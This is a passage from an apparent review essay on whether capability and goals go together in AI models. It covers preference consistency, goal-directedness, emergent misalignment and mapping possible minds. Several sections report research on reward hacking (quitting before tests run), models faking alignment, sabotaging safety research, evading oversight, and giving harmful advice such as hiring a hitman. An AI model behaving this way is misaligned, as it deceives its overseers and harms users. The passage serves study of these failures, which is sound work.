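In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models (47 thousand to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface by repeatedly stepping downhill. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that these models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. In their online summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent and treat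 the effect of length as their most robust finding.

### What the share of variance leaves out

The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that this share has little to do with whether a model pursues a goal. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as extremely incoherent, even though it nearly always did what it was supposed to. A rock, or a broken model that gave the same answer to every question, would count as perfectly coherent. The post also points out that the smallest models in the downhill experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming somewhere else.

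These objections are sound, and the software formula strengthens them. If every check were equally hard, a model that passed 99 per cent of the time would score 99 per cent for incoherence, and one that passed 1 per cent would score 1 per cent, so any gain in capability would count as an equal gain in incoherence.

The finding about length holds up better. Models generally fail more often on long tasks, so if all the checks were equally hard, this formula would give them a lower incoherence there. Yet their incoherence rises, so they must fail in a different way. Suppose a model always passes 95 of the 100 checks on its short tasks and always fails the other 5. Its error is 5 per cent and its incoherence is 0. If it can pass any of the 100 checks on its long tasks, but passes each only 80 per cent of the time, its error is 20 per cent and its incoherence is 80 per cent.

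Whether a system's mistakes are consistent or unpredictable is weak evidence about its goals. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably but wants only to win, and a kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy has no goals.

One member of the research team replied to the post and accepted part of the criticism. The researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for advanced AI, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured. The team first called the measure "incoherence", then changed this to "error-incoherence" in the revised paper.

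They also disagree about what to expect from future models. Hägele and colleagues argue that only a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time act as optimisers of a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect a language model to become one without considerable effort. The post responds with an argument from Claude Opus 4.5, another of Anthropic's models, that an equally tiny fraction of such systems produce grammatical English, yet training produces models that do. This is a good answer, because a property's rarity among all possible systems is very little evidence about whether a process designed to produce it will succeed. AI companies are also already making the kind of effort that Hägele and colleagues say would be needed.

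Hägele and colleagues expect the opposite trend in one case. If developers train a model towards an objective they didn't intend, a more capable model will learn that objective more exactly, and its errors will become more consistent. The researchers couldn't observe this because their tests had well-defined right answers.

### Choices that fit one ranking

Another way to look for a goal is to ask models what they prefer and check whether their answers are consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They also swapped the order, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

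They then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's choices. Because a model may choose differently when asked again, they treated the utility of an outcome as a bell-shaped spread of values with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the means into a probability. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a horse has a mean of 0.2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 0.8, and the model should choose the kayak about 79 per cent of the time. If no set of means and variances predicts the choices well, the model has no single ranking.

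The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by MMLU scores. More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose between each pair at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

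More capable models also came closer to valuing lotteries by von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula. This held to some extent even when the models had to estimate the chances themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by the chances the models gave them. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the larger models' internal activity, so the rankings are reflected in that activity as well as in the models' answers.

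The rankings of more capable models also resembled one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models were trained on much of the same text, so the resemblance may not be evidence that intelligence leads minds to the same values.

The researchers tested whether the wording produced the results by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the questions in seven languages, with typos, with different option labels, and in the middle of long software logs. The utilities hardly changed. But every version required a choice between two options, and a model might be consistent in that format without being consistent in others.

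In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and used two question formats to ask for judgments in dollars about flights, apartments and hotels. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $240 for another, and both rooms cost $200. The first is the better bargain by $60, so the model should answer $60 when asked how much cheaper the second would have to be for the customer not to mind which she gets. If it answers $100, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

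Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, especially between the two types of question. They compared averages over repeated answers, so repeating the questions more times wouldn't have removed the disagreement.

This test is stricter than Mazeika and colleagues' because it requires the distances between options to agree, as well as their order, so a model could always rank the first room above the second and still fail. The models were judging for an imaginary customer, so their answers may not reflect any preferences of their own. The results limit what anyone can conclude from a consistent ranking, but they don't show that the ranking wasn't real.

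### From a preference to an effort

Having a goal involves acting on a ranking as well as having one. The retired teacher ranks the better savings account above her own but hasn't switched to it. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked models open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from. But these answers are still only stated preferences, and the models didn't have to act on them.

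Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave tasks to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, using outcomes such as saving lives in different countries or adopting various policies. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices kept aside for checking, so these models also had consistent preferences.

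Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated from Chinese into English. The instructions described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two pieces without knowing which version each came from.

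If the models had cared about the outcomes in the ordinary sense, they should have written better pieces for the ones they ranked highly. Over 8,400 pairs, Zhou and Ackerman found that the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The margin of error gives a range of 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so the result is indistinguishable from chance.

The models weren't simply writing as well as they could every time, because other changes to the instructions did affect the quality:

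| Change to the instructions | How often the judges preferred the changed version |
|---|---|
| Stressing how much good work matters | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising money for a harmful cause instead of naming no cause | 40.5% |

This is strong evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without working towards the ones it favours. The goal of funding a favoured outcome would explain almost nothing about how well these models wrote, much as the goal of winning money explained very little about how hard the patients with auto-activation deficit squeezed the handgrip.

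It's less clear that the models lack the preferences altogether. A conscientious translator may do equally good work for a dogs' home and a cathedral, even if she can readily say which she would rather support. Developers train models to be helpful on any subject, which could make the quality of their work similarly even. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, although the promise of money for a harmful cause did make a difference. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Preferences may affect a model's answers to questions about the preferred thing itself but not its other work.

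### Ability that goes unused

A model can also be given a goal and make only a half-hearted attempt at it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a low score to a model that tries hard but lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead measure how much of its available skill a model uses:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its ability} - \text{random result}}$$

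The models worked in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Suppose a model has five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks picked at random would reach 15 centimetres on average. The researchers first test how accurately the model can measure a block when that is its only task, and use the result to estimate how high it should be able to build. If they estimate 17 centimetres and its towers average 16.2, its score is $1.2/2 = 0.6$. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of the skill it had.

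Each measurement is typically wrong by about a tenth of the block's height, but a model can measure the same block repeatedly and take the average. All the models that Everitt and colleagues tested measured less often when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without measuring again.

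Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A model's ability did not closely predict how fully it used that ability. GPT-4o could arrange blocks almost perfectly when it had exact instructions, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the goal-directedness score reflects a fairly stable trait. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level that its measuring skill allowed.

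Those eight models are now old, and there are too few of them to show how the score changes with capability. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the simulated world's responses. A low score doesn't imply that a model lacks goals. Developers may have trained it to finish quickly, in which case it would be giving up some precision for speed.

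Since then, models have become able to finish much longer jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives about 12 hours for its Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, is at least 16 hours, the most its current tasks can reliably measure. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to a fifth, but that hardly affects the trend.

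To see what the increase involves, suppose that fatal mistakes strike at a constant rate. GPT-4 would then have had about an 18 per cent chance of ruining a job in each minute's worth of human work:

$$1 - 0.5^{1/3.5} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.5^{1/720} \approx 0.001$$

For Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 720 minutes, the chance of failure per minute of task length is about 0.1 per cent. A model that often lost track of what it was doing could not complete such long tasks. A commenter on the "Hot Mess" post argues that solving a new problem through a long chain of steps requires this kind of coherence, and that AI companies are deliberately training for it. But the people who set METR's tasks choose the objectives, so a long horizon shows only that a model can keep to an aim it has been given.

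### Two kinds of coherence

These results need not conflict, because "coherent" can have two meanings, which another commenter on the post separates. *Relative coherence* is how well the parts of something work together compared with how well those same parts could. *Absolute coherence* is how much it can organise towards an end. An infant can do perhaps five things and uses them efficiently to get food and sleep. An adult has half-finished projects, unused skills and hobbies that interfere with one another, but can organise a wedding. Google probably had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more now.

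Participants in Sohl-Dickstein's survey may have been judging relative coherence, which could well fall as a mind gains more abilities that it has to coordinate. Everitt and colleagues' score is also close to relative coherence, because it compares what a model achieves with what its skills would allow. Time horizons are closer to absolute coherence, because they can grow while a model still fails to use part of its ability, if that ability grows fast enough.

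Error-incoherence and the consistency of preferences are also separate properties. Suppose a translator has improved over ten years. She used to misunderstand the same legal phrase in every contract but has now learned it, so her few remaining mistakes are random slips, mostly in the longest documents. Variance therefore makes up a larger share of her error, although she makes fewer mistakes of every kind. Over the same years she has read more and formed firmer opinions, and her choices between pairs of charities now fit a single ranking. She still works no harder for a client whose charity she likes. She also accepts contracts that would once have been too hard for her, and while translating one she looks up fewer terms than she would if asked only for a glossary.

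She could show any of the trends in these experiments, and we still wouldn't know whether she lives for one thing. To find out, we would have to watch her in many different situations, including when nobody has given her a task. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment comes closest to this, because they tested whether a preference from one situation had an effect in another, and they detected none. But essay competitions are only one kind of situation, and in August 2026 METR reported that a large group of AI agents had kept up coordinated activity that nobody had authorised.

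## Experiments on AI models: capability and values

A model with consistently ranked preferences could in principle rank anything first. To test whether capability limits what a model can value most, researchers can change a trained model's values and check whether it is still as capable. Brain surgery did something similar to EVR, but nobody chose the change or could repeat it.

A language model gains most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict text. Developers then shape its behavior by training it on examples of good answers or rewarding it for answers that people or other models rate highly. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples. Here, a model's "values" are the patterns in what it recommends and how it treats people, whether or not it wants anything.

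### Six thousand pieces of bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026, first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. On eight selected questions, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0 to 20 per cent. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

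Betley and colleagues compared the model trained on insecure code with three others. They trained one on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a security lesson. None of the three developed similar behaviour. The third comparison is the most informative because the code was identical, and the researchers infer that the apparent intention behind the answers made the difference. A programmer who supplies flawed code on request is doing what was asked, but one who supplies it without telling the user probably can't be trusted in other matters either.

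The figure of 20 per cent makes the effect look more common than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers chose those eight questions because they had produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 publicly downloadable models showed it both times they were trained.

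### Did the models stay capable?

A damaged model might recommend a hitman because it no longer understands the question. Betley and colleagues left out incoherent answers, which removes the worst cases but doesn't measure capability. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports scores for a model fine-tuned on wrong information about Brexit or Germany's cannabis law. Its general knowledge score stayed within about one point of the original model's, even in the version that became misaligned. But it got worse at following exact instructions, by five to eight points compared with a version trained on true information.

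The broadest test is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, who fine-tuned eight models on 13 harmful datasets, one at a time. They tested each model's science knowledge, arithmetic and ability to follow instructions. They also measured eight kinds of bad conduct, using questions outside the subject of the training data. Some models already behaved badly on these questions, so Domingues and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the room left for getting worse:

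$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}$$

If a model had been deceptive in half of its answers, a shift of 0.425 would take it to about 71 per cent.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Shift in flattery | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
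| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

In six of the eight models, capability changed by less than two points. Copies trained on good answers to the same questions hardly shifted at all, so the harmful content caused the change, not fine-tuning as such. (Qwen3.8-27B may have escaped because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture.)

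These capability scores don't measure coherence, and the share of coherent answers fell in every model. Qwen3-8B lost more than 26 points of coherence while its capability score rose by one, so it was more impaired than the table suggests. Gemma-4-31B is a clearer case because it became much more deceptive while losing less than one point of coherence.

These results are direct evidence that two models can know the same things, solve the same problems and treat people very differently, at least at the level of ability these models have. They are weaker evidence about final goals, because Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. A model has no obvious aim if it recommends hiring a hitman in one answer and gives ordinary advice about dinner in the next.

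### Learning to cheat

Training that contains no harmful examples can also lead a model to behave badly beyond the training tasks. Developers often reward a model when its code passes automatic tests, and the model may learn to pass by making the program quit before the tests run. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

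Jose and Stastny reproduced this spread from cheating to other bad behavior in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems, with tests altered so that correct solutions would fail and hints about ways to cheat. They then put the trained models in invented situations, including one where a trading assistant could gain a larger role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Some models had never discovered cheating during training, and only the ones that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations.

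Jose and Stastny prevented this with a short addition to the training instructions, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model cheated, but elsewhere it behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. The result resembles what Betley and colleagues found when users had asked for insecure code. In both experiments, whether a narrow habit led to wider misconduct depended on what the habit seemed to mean.

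Jose and Stastny also tried to break the link between cheating and other misconduct before the model learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model then described cheating favourably and kept to that view in debates. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the misconduct scores from separate training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. A model's stated opinion of a kind of conduct can therefore be a poor guide to how that conduct is connected to the rest of its behaviour.

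Other attempts to reproduce the spread have had weaker results. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom built an open version of the Anthropic experiment, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. A reader of their post pointed out that misconduct was rare on every test except the one about framing a colleague. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports cheating without gross misconduct. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that models trained to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Learned cheating can spread to other misconduct, but how far depends heavily on the model and the training.

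### Characters from the training text

While a model processes a word, its internal activity is a long list of numbers. A *direction* is a pattern in those numbers, and researchers can *steer* a model by adding or subtracting it. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million such patterns, and looked for those that grew stronger after training on bad advice or bad code. They narrowed these down to ten that strongly affected misalignment.

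The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made such answers rarer. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. This fits janus's description of a language model as a simulator of characters.

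In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such patterns in four other models. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models by steering single patterns. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

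In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that a model switches to an evil character. If it did, different kinds of harmful training should move it in the same direction. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made its answers more harmful.

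Similarity to the training data, as the original model represented it, predicted where the harm would appear. The more similar a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harm. Bad advice caused much less misalignment when it was rewritten as code with the same content.

This is a good argument against a single switch between good and evil, and Domingues and colleagues' results support it. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the eight kinds of conduct differed by more than 0.20. But in Li and colleagues' account, a change still spreads through connections that existed before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*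 (2026) likewise finds the relevant directions in models without such training.

Ordinary values are connected too. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges ten basic human values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence is close to universalism (concern for everyone) and far from personal achievement. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted a direction for each of the ten values from language models and found that two dimensions accounted for 72.5 per cent of the variation among these directions. Plotted in those two dimensions, the values formed groups much like Schwartz's. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) notes that steering a model towards one value therefore also moves it towards that value's neighbours and away from its opposites.

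Human values don't explain all the connections, however. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used 68 sentences for which people's moral ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with economic value. The small model Qwen2.5 7B conflated these two kinds of value, and its moral and economic ratings of the same sentences had a correlation of 0.73.

### Changing one value at a time

A model's values don't always change together. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that learned to give bad medical advice without becoming harmful elsewhere. The researchers trained them with a penalty for any change in how they answered questions on other subjects. A later conference paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that general misalignment is nevertheless more stable and more efficient than the narrow kind. Experts surveyed in advance had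 failed to predict that narrow training would have broad effects.

Researchers disagree about whether simpler methods, such as stopping training early, also work. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that, in the cases where misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the task by then, so stopping early could keep most of the skill and avoid the misalignment. Betley and colleagues had doubted this because the model they followed kept getting better at the task while its misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better behaved.

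Deliberately adjusting ordinary traits looks more promising. *Model vs. User* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning moved models towards a chosen profile of values. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers extract a direction for each end of the five main personality traits and combine these directions, which may allow fairly fine control over several traits at once.

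The values of these models are thus linked, so changing one also changes related ones unless someone deliberately holds those fixed. These links count against the idea that developers can freely choose each value separately, since some combinations take extra work and the side effects can surprise experts. They don't count against the weak orthogonality thesis, which is only that the combinations are possible. Even the strong form is about what someone could design, and the links may be specific to this way of making minds. A machine trained without any stories about villains might have different links, although small changes to the training data may not be enough to alter them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites a study in which models pretrained on four different selections of data all became misaligned after narrow training.

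### Does capability pull values in one direction?

These experiments don't show that capability itself favours some values over others, though more capable models do sometimes react more strongly to harmful training. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models but a rate of about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect, which was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters.

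Training can also move models back from harm, so even a firm link with size would not mean that intelligence draws them towards it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated its harmful answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that such quick recoveries can depend on a superficial feature of the training answers, their length. But when the researchers evened out the lengths, they could still misalign and realign models repeatedly.

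To show that greater capability moves models' values in one direction, researchers would have to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same text, then train copies of each towards opposed values with equal effort. Suppose one copy of each model was trained to be kind and the other to be unkind, and the small models' copies scored 80 and 20 out of 100 for kindness across many situations. If the large models' copies scored 85 and 75, greater capability would seem to move both towards kindness. Scores of 95 and 5 would mean that the large models had learned more fully whichever values they were trained towards. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with different text, to rule out the effect of shared training text, which may explain why Mazeika and colleagues found such similar preferences in their more capable models.

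Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The closest is Schreiber and Goldstein's. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the copies' conduct on a ten-point scale. The gap between the copies was about 1 point in a 235-billion-parameter model and between 3 and 4.5 points in a 671-billion-parameter one. A pull toward the same values in larger models would have narrowed the gap instead. But different companies had trained the two models on different text, and training on secure code teaches a model good programming more than kindness.

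## Mapping and counting possible minds, and where human minds lie

The AI models in these experiments all learned from human writing, and the people, birds, ants and slime moulds in the earlier studies all descend from the same early cells. Such a closely related sample can't show how intelligence and goals go together in minds generally. Several writers have therefore tried to describe the whole range of possible minds, mostly by mapping it and occasionally by counting the minds in it.

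### Maps without a scale

In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published the paper *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. As Yampolskiy (2014) explains in *The Universe of Minds*, Sloman wanted researchers to compare what different systems can do instead of dividing the universe into things with minds and things without. He expected many discontinuities rather than a single dividing line or a smooth scale.

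Several of the contrasts he listed concern goals. Some minds can put off pursuing a goal, while others must pursue it at once. Some also have motives about their motives, like a smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes. *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Sloman, 2008) discusses a related ability, representing beliefs and goals without adopting them, which lets a mind know about any number of goals it doesn't have. For example, if a man believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy, his neighbour has to represent that belief and that goal to predict what he will do, but doesn't have to share either.

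Sloman also doubts that comparing two designs has to produce a number or even a ranking. The result could be more like a consumer magazine's report on washing machines, in which one model is gentler on wool and another is cheaper to run.

*The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) includes in that space the minds that evolved on Earth, any that evolved elsewhere, those that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people could build. Shanahan expects some of these minds to have only some of the capacities that occur together in humans. For example, a machine might understand its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

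Later maps usually have only a few axes. In *The Book of Minds* (2022), the science writer Philip Ball suggests intelligence, inner experience, memory and purpose, though he accepts that nobody yet knows the right ones. On his map, people form a cloud, perhaps with a cloud of chimpanzees nearby and various birds and octopuses scattered further off. He sees no particular reason to regard the human location as special, so he wonders why engineers should try to steer AI towards it.

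Drawing separate axes for intelligence and purpose, as Bostrom also did, doesn't show that the two are independent. Whether they are depends on which parts of the map are empty, and why.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, plots capacity for consciousness against likeness to humans and finds nothing in the corner for things that are highly conscious but very unlike us, which he calls the void of inscrutability. Something might behave in ways as complex as a human society, yet nobody could make sense of it or find any way of sharing a world with it. Shanahan, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, thinks that the word "conscious" has no use there, even in the claim that the thing might be conscious in a way we could never discover. The corner is therefore empty because of how people use a word, and its emptiness is not evidence about what could exist. Shanahan describes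 the diagram as philosophically problematic and its purpose as purely rhetorical.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, find larger gaps. One of their three maps has axes for computational complexity, interaction between agents, and agency. Living things are spread along the agency axis, with humans near the top, while artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. The researchers suggest that gaps like this reflect accidents of evolution, physical limits and the difficulty of building certain designs, so minds that would fall in a gap may still be possible.

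At first sight, this map seems to show that capability and goals come apart. But Solé and colleagues define agency by its effect on survival:

$$\mathscr{A} = \left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi}\right|$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and $J$ measures the system's expected distance from breakdown over some period. Agency is how much $J$ changes when $\pi$ changes. A mouse that stops running from cats soon dies, so its agency is high. A chess program survives whether it wins or loses, because someone can always restart it. By this definition, a paperclip maximiser with a thousand secure backups would have very little agency, however hard it worked to make paperclips. The map shows that today's machines don't have to work to stay in existence, which doesn't mean that they have no goals.

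Solé and colleagues also map simpler systems, such as single cells and slime moulds. They place the systems on that map only relative to one another, and note that the space "is not metric". If the same is true of the agency map, the width of its gap has no meaning.

### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argues that if an accurate simulation of a mind is itself a mind, we can treat every mind as a computer program. A program is a string of noughts and ones, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. On this view, there are infinitely many possible minds, because we could copy a mind whose favourite number is 7, change the copy's favourite to 8, and carry on for ever. Only about 100 billion human beings have ever lived, and Yampolskiy regards the differences between them as trivial.

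Someone could in principle list all the minds by going through the whole numbers and keeping those that encode a mind. The difficulty is telling which ones do. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding from a program's code whether it will behave in some specified way. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the test, which makes it workable but will miss some very slow minds.

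Shares are also hard to define in an infinite collection of minds. All the humans who have ever lived make up a share of zero, but so does any finite group, including every mind that anyone could build from the matter in the observable universe. Any weighting that adds up to 100 per cent has to favour some minds over others, because equal weights for infinitely many separate minds would add up to either zero or infinity.

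In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky keeps the number of possible minds finite by considering only those that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that *all* such minds do something then has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that *at least one* does something has as many chances to be true. He advises readers not to generalise about minds at all, and to ask instead why a mind with a particular makeup would behave as it does.

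This is good advice for anyone who assumes that a machine must do what she would do in its place. But the huge number is weaker evidence than it seems, because these chances are not independent. No program of any length can find the largest prime number, for example, because there isn't one. Yudkowsky allows for this by claiming only that for almost any *logically consistent* property, some possible mind has it. To show that brilliance and a love of paperclips are consistent, we still need the sort of argument that he and Armstrong give about how such a mind would work.

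### Counting consistent preferences

David Manheim, in *Most Minds are Irrational*, tries to calculate what proportion of possible agents are rational. He begins with agents that have a preference between every two items on a list. For ten items there are 45 pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are $2^{45}$ possible sets of preferences. A set is free of circles only if all the items fit into a single order from best to worst, and ten items have $10!$ orders, or $10 \times 9 \times 8 \times \dots \times 1$. For $k$ items, the share without circles is

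$$\frac{k!}{2^{k(k-1)/2}}$$

| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without circles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With ten items, nearly every agent has at least one circle that somebody like the dean could exploit.

The count leaves out anyone who is indifferent between two items, as well as the owner of the Fabergé egg, who had no preference either way. Manheim expects that including agents with such gaps would raise the share but leave it minuscule. The test is also all or nothing, so an agent that ranks ten items perfectly except for one reversed pair can fail it, just like an agent that tosses a coin for every pair. But even if we forgave one reversed pair, the number of acceptable sets would grow at most 37 times, so no more than about 1 in 260,000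 would pass.

For chess, Manheim uses an estimate by the mathematician Claude Shannon that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each of 40 turns. If only one of them is best each time, the chance of finding all 40 by picking at random is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{30}\right)^{40} \approx 10^{-59}$$

An agent that doesn't know the rules does even worse. At the start of the game, it could try to move any of its 16 pieces to any of the 63 other squares. Only 20 of these 1,008 moves are legal, and in Manheim's version an illegal move forfeits the game.

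If only perfect play counted as rational, there would be no rational chess players, since even human champions make mistakes. A commenter on Manheim's essay relays the researcher Vanessa Kosoy's point that a strong player serves the goal of winning better than a weak one. The commenter infers that many imperfect players are somewhat rational, but still expects almost all possible players to be hopeless. A program that picks legal moves at random wins only occasionally, and only against some of the worst programs.

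Almost all of these players would lose to a perfect opponent, so someone could say they were successfully pursuing defeat. Manheim rejects goals that an observer picks after seeing the result. If he allowed them, the count would become trivial because any behaviour maximises something, as in Shah's argument about the twitching creature.

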